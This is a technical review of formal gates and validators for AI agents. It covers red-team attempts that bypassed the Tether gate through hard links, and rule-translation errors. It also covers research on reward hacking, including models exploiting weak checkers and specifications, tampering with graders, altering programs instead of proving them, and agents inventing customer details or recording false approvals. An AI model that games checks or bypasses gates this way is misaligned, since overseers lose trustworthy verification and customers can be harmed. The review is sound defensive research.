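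The researchers also used runs from the benchmarks to improve the policy, so it may do less well on unfamiliar tasks. Because the runs were recordings, the test didn't measure how many tasks agents would finish after a block. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, and Tether blocks every attack plus 4.7 percent of harmless runs, only about one block in 48 stops an attack.

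The proof covers the policy but not the translation from operating-system requests to actions. An agent instructed to get past an early version of Tether succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attempt succeeded. The attacks covered ten tasks in a simple test environment, so other gaps may remain.

Like other staging systems, Tether can't undo a network request that its proxy has already forwarded, even if a later action in the same command breaks the policy.

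### The gap between check and use

The world may change after a check but before the action takes effect. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In a classic attack, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one before the program opens it. The same problem occurs without an attacker when a flight departs between the check and the cancellation.

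The length of the gap matters. If other people's changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length t is

1 − e^(−λt).

If a record changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes during a 50-millisecond gap between the check and the action is about one in 72,000. The chance rises to 8 percent if a person takes five minutes to approve the action. An attacker who can choose when to make the change may succeed far more often.

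Software can close the gap by locking the data from the check until the change is complete, although this makes anyone else who needs the data wait. It can also note the version of every record that the check used and reject the action if any version has changed. Similarly, Terraform refuses to apply a saved preview if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the preview was made, but this check doesn't detect changes that somebody made directly in the cloud.

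It also helps to carry out exactly what the validator examined. If a gate tests a script in a sandbox and then runs it again on the real system, the second run may differ because the time, a random number or a reply from the network is different. A malicious script can also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there. Tether avoids this by keeping the file changes from the run it checked. Such a system must still handle changes that other programs make to the same files during the run, because applying the saved changes could overwrite them.

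A robot can only check again as often as possible and leave enough space for whatever may have changed since the last measurement, because it can't lock the room or compare version numbers. If half a second passes between the camera image and the motor's response, a person walking at 2 metres per second may be a metre from the position used in the check, and the safety distance has to include that metre.

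## Measurements of errors and gaps in the rules themselves

A sound validator enforces its rules even when they are wrong, so its value also depends on how accurately people and language models turn a policy into formal rules.

### From a sentence to a formal rule

A formal rule can use only a fixed vocabulary, such as the names of the tools, their arguments and the fields of a database. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a program to generate this vocabulary from the tools' descriptions. A language model then reads the policy and writes rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. One program checks the syntax and vocabulary, and another language model compares the rules with the original text. If either finds a problem, the first model tries again. *QuadSentinel* (2025) describes a similar process. A model splits a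 policy book into single statements and then translates them, and experts can review the result.

A planning task in PDDL has two files. The domain file describes the actions, as the table in the blocks example does, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the experiments below, the model receives the domain file and writes the problem file.

Suppose the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. A file with a missing bracket doesn't parse, so no planner can read it. The goal "A on B and B on A" parses, but no plan can reach it. The goal "A on B" parses, and a planner finds a plan that VAL accepts, but C ends up on the table beside the other two blocks. This last error shows up only when someone compares the file with the intended task.

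Rules for cloud infrastructure can fail in the same way. In *ARPACCINO*, Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025) describe an instruction to allow only virtual machines with four cores. Their system wrote a rule that rejects a Terraform preview if any machine in it has a different number. The rule works for the single machine in the example, but it reads only the top level of the preview. Terraform lists machines from nested modules elsewhere, so a nested machine with 64 cores would pass. The policy engine's built-in check covers only syntax, so Romeo and colleagues have a human expert review what each rule means.

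### Planetarium and later measurements

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for measuring whether a problem file has the right meaning. It pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct files in three domains: Blocksworld, Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others only summarise the task, such as by asking the robot to gather all the balls in one room.

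Two correct files can look different. In the blocks example, the goal "A on B and B on C" also forces C to be on the table, A to be clear and the hand to be empty. A file that adds these facts describes the same problem. Planetarium therefore compares files as follows:

1. It turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object, a node for every stated fact, and links from each fact to its objects.
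2. It adds to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

If the task doesn't specify which objects to use, as in "build a tower of three blocks", the program matches the initial states and the goals separately, so the tower can use any three blocks. Zuo and colleagues prove that this method accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent problems.

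Of the files GPT-4o produced, 96.1 percent parsed and 94.4 percent had a plan, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. About 74 percent of the files that had a plan were therefore wrong, and a test that only checked for a valid plan would have accepted them all. Gemma 2 27B, the best model with extra training on the task, produced files with the right meaning in 34.2 percent of cases.

In many of these errors, the models divided objects into types, although the Blocksworld and Gripper domain files in the prompt have no types. This had little to do with misreading the description, as the models had probably seen other versions of these domains in training. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

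*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on about 60 problems per run. A model could revise its file twice, using feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and an LLM judge. It also included problems that involve time or quantities. Each range in the table covers runs with and without a worked example in the prompt.

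| Model | Planetarium: right meaning | Time or quantities: passed all checks | Time or quantities: matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

On these three domains, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got at least 93 percent right on the first attempt, before any feedback, so the 2024 scores no longer reflect how strong models perform there.

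The last column is harder to interpret because a file matches only if it lists the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise as the reference, though names may differ. Without a worked example, only 77 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's Planetarium files matched, although all of them had the right meaning. The low scores for time and quantities therefore reflect both harmless differences and real errors, such as a missing starting amount.

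The descriptions in these benchmarks also stay close to the structure of PDDL, which company policies seldom do. For rules in temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found accuracy between 44 and 86 percent, depending on how the system resolved ambiguous wording. Those figures predate current models too.

### One refund rule and two formulas

Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Refund an order only if it arrived damaged or late and the customer has asked for a refund." Let d mean that the order arrived damaged, l that it arrived late, and a that the customer has asked for a refund. Two translations are

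F₁: refund ⇒ (d ∨ l) ∧ a

F₂: refund ⇒ d ∨ (l ∧ a).

Both formulas parse and contain all three conditions in the order of the sentence, but F₁ requires a request for every refund, while F₂ allows a refund for a damaged order without a request.

A customer reports that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a replacement. The agent plans to look up the order, confirm the damage and refund the price. A validator with F₁ rejects the plan because the customer did not ask for a refund, while a validator with F₂ accepts it.

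The three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the formulas give the same result for six of them. They differ only when the order is damaged and the customer has not asked for a refund. If every customer in the test set asks for one, the tests won't detect the difference.

### Methods for finding errors

The simplest audit is to go through the policy clause by clause. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking that at least one formal rule represents each requirement. This check finds omitted clauses, but F₂ would pass because it represents the whole sentence.

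Tracing each rule back to its source can show what the written policy leaves out. Mondl and colleagues labelled their rules by source in a test of an assistant for medical records. Of the 29 rules that blocked something, 15 came from the written policy and 14 came from the code of an existing tool server, which enforced requirements that the policy did not state.

Their system also looks for rules that no action could satisfy together and for rules that can never have any effect. F₂ would pass this check too, because it contradicts nothing. A consistent set of rules can still prevent the agent from doing its work. Mondl and colleagues used an 88-rule policy that Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had drawn up with the help of language models in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Hong's team had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues applied their larger, generated set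 to recorded runs. On ordinary tasks, it blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

They interpret the high block rate as evidence of broader coverage. The rate could equally mean that the rules stop almost all legitimate changes, since the experiment did not measure how many tasks the agent finished. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each change.

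Back-translation can catch a formula that is consistent but wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a method in which a language model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and then writes a second formula from that English alone. An SMT solver searches for a case in which the two formulas give different answers. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent; otherwise, the solver returns an example that a person can judge without reading any logic. For F₁ and F₂, it would return a damaged order with no refund request, and the shop's manager could say whether the agent should pay.

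Amrollahi and colleagues applied the method to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two formulas agreed for 45 to 67 percent of the rules. Up to three rounds of repair raised this to between 79 and 86 percent when each model diagnosed its own errors. When Claude diagnosed GPT's errors instead, agreement reached 91 percent on the traffic rules and 95 percent on the hunting and fishing rules. GPT had attributed almost every error to the first translation step, largely because it was instructed to examine that step first.

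A rule can pass the solver's check and still have the wrong meaning. Separately, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. It flagged a change of meaning in about 15 percent of the rules that had passed the solver's check and 31 percent of those that had failed. Because many more rules had passed, they made up 57 of the 80 flagged rules. These counts are rough because the small model makes mistakes on legal text, but a reviewer who read only the failed rules would still miss most of the suspected errors.

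The method can also miss omissions. If the first formula drops a condition, the English version lacks it too, and so does the second formula. A separate translator working from the original text would still see the condition, but two models can misread a sentence in the same way, just as LLM judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. The Texas experiment did not test separate translations.

No kind of repair worked for twenty-six of the rules. Some needed a term that the vocabulary lacked. Others contained an exception, set a limit that depended on another quantity, or mixed "and" with "or", as the refund rule does. Company policies contain many clauses like these.

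Asking another language model whether a translation is faithful is easier but much less reliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 files by hand and agreed with their LLM judge on 13. The judge had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Wrong rejections can do damage because the model then tries to repair a file that was already correct. In one set of delivery and satellite problems, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67 to 57 percent during repair.

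Some errors appear only when researchers run a gate on cases with known answers. This kind of test showed that an airline baggage gate had blocked 40 legitimate changes. Soteria also reports correcting some of its formulas only after an audit of the results.

### What accurate rules still leave uncovered

Some rules need judgement. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks and found that ordinary software could enforce 93 of them, or 74 percent. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a tool's arguments with the database. Most of the remaining 33 concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. One airline rule reads, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." It is unclear whether a customer who writes that the delay ruined a holiday is asking for compensation.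 Hong and colleagues suggest a precise substitute, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this substitute, but it would also block compensation for customers who ask in other words.

The share of enforceable rules varied from 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. These benchmarks are unusual in stating rules. Of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, 68 gave no requirements or only vague goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. One benchmark for sales software included two nearly identical questions about a customer but expected the agent to refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other, so no single rule could satisfy both.

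The model of the world can also leave out effects, as it did with hard links in an early version of Tether. The same problem can arise when people write the rules. The vocabulary for the Texas laws lacked a term, and the two translations replaced it with different approximations.

A validator may be unable to read the facts a rule depends on. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks documents against company policies, turns each condition into a true-or-false question about the text and applies the formal rule to the answers. A wrong answer produces a wrong verdict even if the rule is correct. When the system misses a known violation, a language model judges whether the rule or the reading of the document caused the error. *VIGIL* (2026) has a translator that marks a rule "Unsupported" when it can't connect the rule to the recorded actions, which makes such gaps visible.

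Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems and found that none fully checked whether an account number or other credential was genuine. Agents in the Verifier Tax study exploited this gap when they looked up customers with invented details.

Several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. If refunds above 50 dollars need approval but the gate checks each refund separately, an agent can pay out 500 dollars without approval by making ten refunds of 50 dollars. Cedar has this limitation by design, because it keeps no record of earlier requests. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work. A gate that read each message separately failed in this way in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a divided record.

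Finally, rules become outdated when the system or the policy changes. Romeo and colleagues mention this problem, which engineers call policy drift, but do not measure it. Mondl and colleagues' software compares its rules with the current request format whenever it loads them, so it raises an error if a field has been renamed. It raises no error if the policy changes but the old rule still fits the format, as when a refund limit drops from 50 dollars to 30. In a documented case of a related mismatch, models added types from other versions of the same domains to Planetarium files.

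### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues consider specification the field's main bottleneck. Their review searched six databases in May 2026 and found 71 separate records. One reviewer excluded 24 after reading the titles and abstracts and another nine after reading the full texts, leaving 38 studies.

The review rates its nine main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine with four levels of certainty (High, Moderate, Low and Very Low). Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four possible problems: weak study design, conflicting results, a narrow setting, and too little data. Seven claims end at Very Low, including the Planetarium result, the Verifier Tax result and the claim that runtime enforcement can achieve 100 percent compliance. A Very Low grade means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Rosa and colleagues'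 results support the low grade for the Planetarium figures, but the review still uses those figures as its main evidence on translation.

The review grades two claims Moderate. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a broad safety test. The other is that language models write syntactically valid temporal logic more than 90 percent of the time, though this figure doesn't measure whether the logic has the right meaning. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and by that standard all nine claims would be Very Low. The review tells readers who prefer the stricter standard to lower each grade by one level, but starting at Low instead of High is a difference of two levels.

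The review also concludes that no approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. This conclusion is not among the nine graded claims. Part of it follows from the theoretical limits on checking arbitrary programs, which prevent any gate for agents that write unrestricted code from having all five properties.

Dantas and colleagues report weaknesses in how their review selected studies. The reviewer kept no individual records of the original screening, so nobody can retrace it study by study. In September 2026, three of the authors screened the 37 records from a repeated search. They mostly agreed, but the search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three authors judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope. These three studies all concern translation into temporal logic and form part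 of the evidence for one of the two Moderate claims. The screeners also unanimously accepted 11 studies that the review had left out, ten of which were available at the time of the first search.

Another six of the 38 are general surveys or early papers on how language models reason and use tools, and they propose no way to specify, verify or enforce anything. One of the eight search phrases named AgentSpec, AgentGuard and VeriGuard, so those systems were easier to find than lesser-known ones.

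## Experiments in which models satisfy a checker without doing the task

A wrong output can get past a checker because the model made an ordinary mistake that the checker missed. A model can also learn to produce such outputs regularly because its training rewarded whatever the checker accepted. Or it can reach a forbidden result by a route that the checker never examines. Researchers often loosely call all of these "reward hacking", but the remedies differ. Better tests catch more ordinary mistakes, and a more accurate reward removes the incentive to exploit the checker's faults. An unexamined route is a failure of complete mediation (checking every action), so better rules can't fix it.

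Most of the evidence concerns models that write programs, proofs or answers to puzzles. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in training and found none that trained a model against checkers for agents' long tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence about checkers in general than about gates on tool calls.

### What happens when training rewards acceptance

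Many current models have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Since the reward depends only on whether the program accepts the answer, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one.

Suppose that 20 percent of a model's outputs are right, 10 percent are wrong but accepted, and the checker rejects the other 70 percent. If training keeps only accepted outputs and leaves their proportions unchanged, the new shares are

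20 / 30 ≈ 67 percent right and 10 / 30 ≈ 33 percent wrong.

The acceptance rate has risen from 30 to 100 percent. The model has improved, because right answers have more than tripled, but so have wrong answers that pass. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes RLVR as a filter of this kind, which makes accepted answers more common without changing the mix among them.

If the mix does change, correctness can fall while the reward rises. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for a checker that never rejects a right answer. Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of right outputs is then p(1 − q). While p is rising, that share falls whenever

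p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the loss from a worse mix of accepted outputs, and the right side is the gain from more acceptance. In the example, p = 0.3 and q = 1/3. When acceptance rises by one percentage point, correctness falls if q rises by more than about 2.2 points. If training raised p to 0.9 and q to 0.8, the reward would triple, but only 18 percent of outputs would be right, compared with 20 percent at the start.

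Moya and colleagues also work out when q rises. They divide outputs into right ones (G), wrong ones that pass (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the average direction in which the model's parameters must move to make its outputs more likely. During idealised, continuous training, q rises exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also pushes the model towards wrong answers that pass the checker, but it can be negative, which slows or reverses the growth of q. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because wrong answers then supply more of the reward.

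In a toy model with one output of each kind, each output has its own adjustable score, and the standard softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The two terms are then −1 and 2q, so q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, rises only if it is already above one half. A language model's outputs share parameters, so its threshold can be higher or lower than that. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose when q started at 10 percent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 percent, and fell throughout when it started at 50 percent.

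### Why detection needs outside audits

Two training runs could use the same model, problems and checker, with every accepted answer right in one run and some accepted answers wrong in the other. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so both runs would produce the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm that relies only on those records must go off equally often in both.

Moya and colleagues prove this and two further limits. Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, no method that uses only the training record is guaranteed to identify them, or to make them rarer without also making right answers rarer. More detailed logs of the same verdicts don't help, but an audit does, because a person or a better test judges some accepted answers independently of the checker.

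The researchers tested this with a small language model on a text-editing task. Their checker examined only part of each answer, and they wrote prompts that made it easy to give a wrong answer the checker would accept. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers to new problems, but only 2.2 percent were right. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 percent were right. Auditing all of them raised this to 97.2 percent. Human auditors would make mistakes, but these audits made none, so the figures show what correct audits can achieve under favourable conditions.

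### Honest mistakes and exploitable faults

Many faulty checkers do far less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of each of several small models on 250 programming tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred. In the main comparison, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the one trained with the larger set.

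The wrong programs that passed were present from the first training steps and did not become more common, even when Zhang doubled the training from 400 steps to 800. Untrained models made the same errors. This fits ordinary mistakes better than learned exploitation, although larger models or longer training might behave differently. Zhang also confirmed that about 48 percent of the suspect programs in the main comparison were wrong, so the stricter tests were imperfect too.

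A small audit before training predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the errors that training later rewarded.

The type of checker error matters more than the overall error rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added artificial faults to an exact arithmetic checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting right answers written in a certain format. When the checker accepted wrong answers with a recognisable feature, learning stopped early or performance collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy in one set of these runs was 85.6 percent with the exact checker, 64.3 percent when the checker accepted wrong answers with one such feature, and 0.6 percent with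 another. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the feature and whether producing it interfered with the calculation.

### An exact checker made worse in seven ways

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies access rules, which are closer to the gates that agents face. A rule allows or blocks each request according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features settle each decision. A model with four billion parameters had to give the decision and name the features behind it. The exact score rewards naming relevant features and penalises naming irrelevant ones.

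The researchers trained the model against each of seven kinds of degraded checker for 150 steps, while measuring its true score with the exact checker. They also audited the checkers by comparing how they ranked pairs of explanations. The selection error is the chance that a checker ranks the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half, so random choice gives an error of 0.5. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

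| Fault in the checker | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only how many relevant features the model names | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
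| Misreads 30% | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one current rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses an LLM judge to read the explanation | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The model exploited the two checkers that let it name irrelevant features without penalty. On new cases, these checkers gave average scores of at least 0.94 while the true scores fell below their starting point. The checker that scored only decisions soon gave almost every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The checkers with the missing rule and the confused features did little harm because they still usually ranked the better explanation higher.

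The audit predicted the type of outcome fairly well when the researchers combined it with a short trial run to see how often the reward stopped varying. It also indicated that the LLM judge would be harmless, although the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it. For checkers that overrate explanations, the loss of true score compared with exact training was roughly

1.81 × selection error × share of steps with a usable reward signal.

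The factor was 0.77 for checkers that underrate explanations. With a selection error of 0.2 and a usable signal in 60 percent of steps, the predicted loss is about 0.22 for a checker that overrates explanations and 0.09 for one that underrates them. However, the researchers fitted these factors after the runs had finished.

In ten runs with different software, the checker that tested only whether the named features were enough always lowered the true score, by a clear margin in seven cases. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference. This kind of audit is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous checkers than for predicting how much harm they will do.

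The model's learned habit of naming too many features also carried over to real access policies it had not seen. It still scored highest of the models compared on a common combined performance measure, because the real policies happened to favour long lists.

### The same answer under two checkers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) looks for learned shortcuts in released models. In each task, the model must find a general rule that explains the labels on a set of examples. The ordinary checker tests whether the answer gives the right labels for those examples. A stricter checker tests the same answer after renaming the objects without changing their properties or relations. A general rule still works, but an answer tied to the particular examples fails. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check and failed the stricter one.

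Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. The table gives results for some of them.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved under the stricter check | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
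| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

More than 90 percent of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. With extra reasoning, GPT-5 mini found a greater number of both general rules and shortcuts. The eight models that, as far as the researchers could tell, had not gone through RLVR took no shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to RLVR. Their comparison of released models is weak evidence for this, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts despite being trained with RLVR. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards under the two checks separated at about step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, while for the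 copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per checker and one kind of task, but it shows that a faulty reward can cause shortcuts and that correcting the reward can prevent them.

### Weak specifications in machine-checked code

Formal proof removes many of a checker's errors, but the specification can still cause false accepts. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns zero satisfies this specification, and the proof is correct. If the specification doesn't constrain the result at all, the verifier still checks things such as whether the program stops, but almost any result will pass.

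Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The tasks used Dafny, Verus and Lean, three languages for verified programs. Together, nine models solved 82 percent of the tested tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 percent. These were 2025 models without special training, so the scores are out of date.

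The researchers then inspected a small random sample of the successes. About 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications that a language model had translated badly from another language. An LLM judge had already compared the translations with their sources but did not catch every error. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the researchers regarded as correct answers rather than cheating.

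A verifier can accept nearly all of a model's programs even when their specifications are almost empty. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of its programs on one benchmark, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs stated any condition on their result, and 1.9 percent tied that condition to a separate specification. The system's prompt had not called for such conditions, and 92.6 percent of all the programs passed ordinary tests. Most of the code was therefore probably correct, but the proofs provided little evidence of this.

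Their own system requires every verified part to refer to a separate specification. Even then, 11.5 percent of fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. Errors in the tests or in translating the code could explain some of these failures. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 also passed further checks, including one that runs the specification on right and wrong answers.

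Training against weak specifications makes the problem worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a model with a reward when the Dafny verifier accepted its program and partial credit when the code only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum. Tan examined outputs for five of these tasks and found that the model often relied on specifications that were too weak or already contained the solution. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the gain was real.

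Tan used a language model's ratings to cut the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks to 1,149, removing those that were too easy or had unfaithful or revealing specifications. On the remaining tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7 percent and ended at 9.7 percent. A later run used a larger model, allowed four attempts with error messages, and penalised changes to the specification and attempts to bypass the proof. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. Because several things changed at once, the run doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

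Experts write weak specifications too. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier study that found ten specification bugs, each of which let an incorrect program pass, in six verified systems. *DafnyCert* proposes an objective test, which counts a specification as weak if two programs satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. In the example above, the programs could return 0 and 5 for the list 3, 5. The test has limits, because some specifications deliberately allow several answers, and one that allows a single answer may require the wrong one.

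### Routes that the checker does not watch

In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) had models add proof annotations to existing programs and found that the models sometimes changed the programs instead. The verifier can't detect this because it checks only the version it receives, so a model can obtain a valid proof about a different program from the one it was given. DafnyPro therefore removes the annotations from the model's output and rejects the output if the remaining program differs from the original. The researchers do not report how often this comparison rejected an output.

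Bursuc and colleagues also kept the specification out of the model's control and rejected commands that make the verifier accept an unproved statement as an axiom. They inspected a small sample and found no cheating beyond what these checks had already caught. Against known bypasses, the checks are a stronger defence than a detector that catches only some cases, because ordinary software can enforce them every time.

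Gupta and Joshi report on experiments in which models could alter the program that graded them. Two of eight models learned to do this without earlier exposure to such behaviour. Six models were first trained on examples, 1.2 percent of which contained the behaviour. Two of the six began tampering with the grader within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. In another experiment, one model's rate of tampering reached 99.9 percent, and a penalty based on the model's internal activity reduced it to 24.9 percent. A grader that the model can't modify would prevent this tampering.

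### Which defences have evidence behind them

The best evidence supports correcting the reward itself. Helff and colleagues' stricter checker prevented shortcuts in a direct comparison, and Moya and colleagues' audits reversed a severe decline, but both results come from narrow tasks. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false accepts during training, each using only one task or a few models.

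Making a judge more resistant also helps, at least against known attacks. In one surveyed study, extra training of the judge reduced the average number of false accepts per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses the researchers had seen before. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. In another study, making graders of tool-using agents more resistant reduced successful exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering task success, but the researchers measured this on finished models, not during training.

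Zhang and Arunkumar and colleagues found that auditing checkers before training can reveal faults with few resources. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, which tests a program with many generated inputs, to checkers for code and tool calls. Finding a fault this way shows that the checker needs repair, but not whether a model would have learned to exploit it.

Comparing the code, the specification and the description can reveal a specification that is valid but wrong. Vempaty and colleagues name Clover, an earlier system that makes such comparisons, as a complement to their check. Bad translations got past Bursuc and colleagues' judge, which is a reason not to rely on a language model's comparison alone. Running the specification on answers known to be right or wrong gives firmer evidence, but only for the cases tested.

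### When a model meets the gate only in use

A validator's refusal normally adds text to the agent's current run without changing the model's parameters, so the gradual drift seen in training can't occur. But retries still select for proposals that pass the validator, including wrong ones. If an agent makes independent proposals in the proportions of the earlier example until one passes, the accepted proposal is wrong a third of the time.

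Refusals can also guide the agent's next proposal. If a gate reports that the customer's approval is missing, the agent can ask the customer for it. But if the rule checks only for a record of approval, as Agent-C's does, the agent could instead record an approval that the customer never gave. The experiments with refusals measured how often agents recovered and finished their tasks, but they did not separate real corrections from changes that only satisfied the rule.

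A model may also use shortcuts learned in earlier training when it faces a new validator. Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano without training the models further. GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, however, so the risk varies greatly between models, and results on puzzles are weak evidence of how often an agent would take similar shortcuts when handling a refund.

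If an operator trains the next model on accepted runs from the gate's logs, the training problem returns, because errors that passed, such as the lookups with invented details in the Verifier Tax study, become examples to imitate. The operator can reduce this risk by having people compare a random sample of accepted runs with what the customers wanted.

A sound gate's guarantee holds even if the agent was trained against it, but that training can push the agent towards harmful actions that the specification permits, or towards ways of bypassing the gate.

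## Deployed products and incidents

Large technology companies now offer gates for AI agents, but have published much more about how these products work than about how well they work. The best figures from real use are for human approval and LLM judges, which formal validators are supposed to replace or support.

### AWS Greenlight

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced Greenlight on 1 December 2026 and offers it as a preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how a company sets it up and runs it:

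1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network addresses, and the company's staff decide which connections to allow.
2. The staff choose material such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The staff see which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed change would block, then accept or reject it.
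5. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent's own software checks each tool call against the approved rules, so the agent can't change or skip the check.

The third step can catch problems that no single rule reveals. Suppose an agent may not read the payroll database, but it may start a reporting job and read the job's output. If the job can read the payroll database, together these permissions let the agent see everyone's salary. According to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Greenlight looks for such combinations of access.

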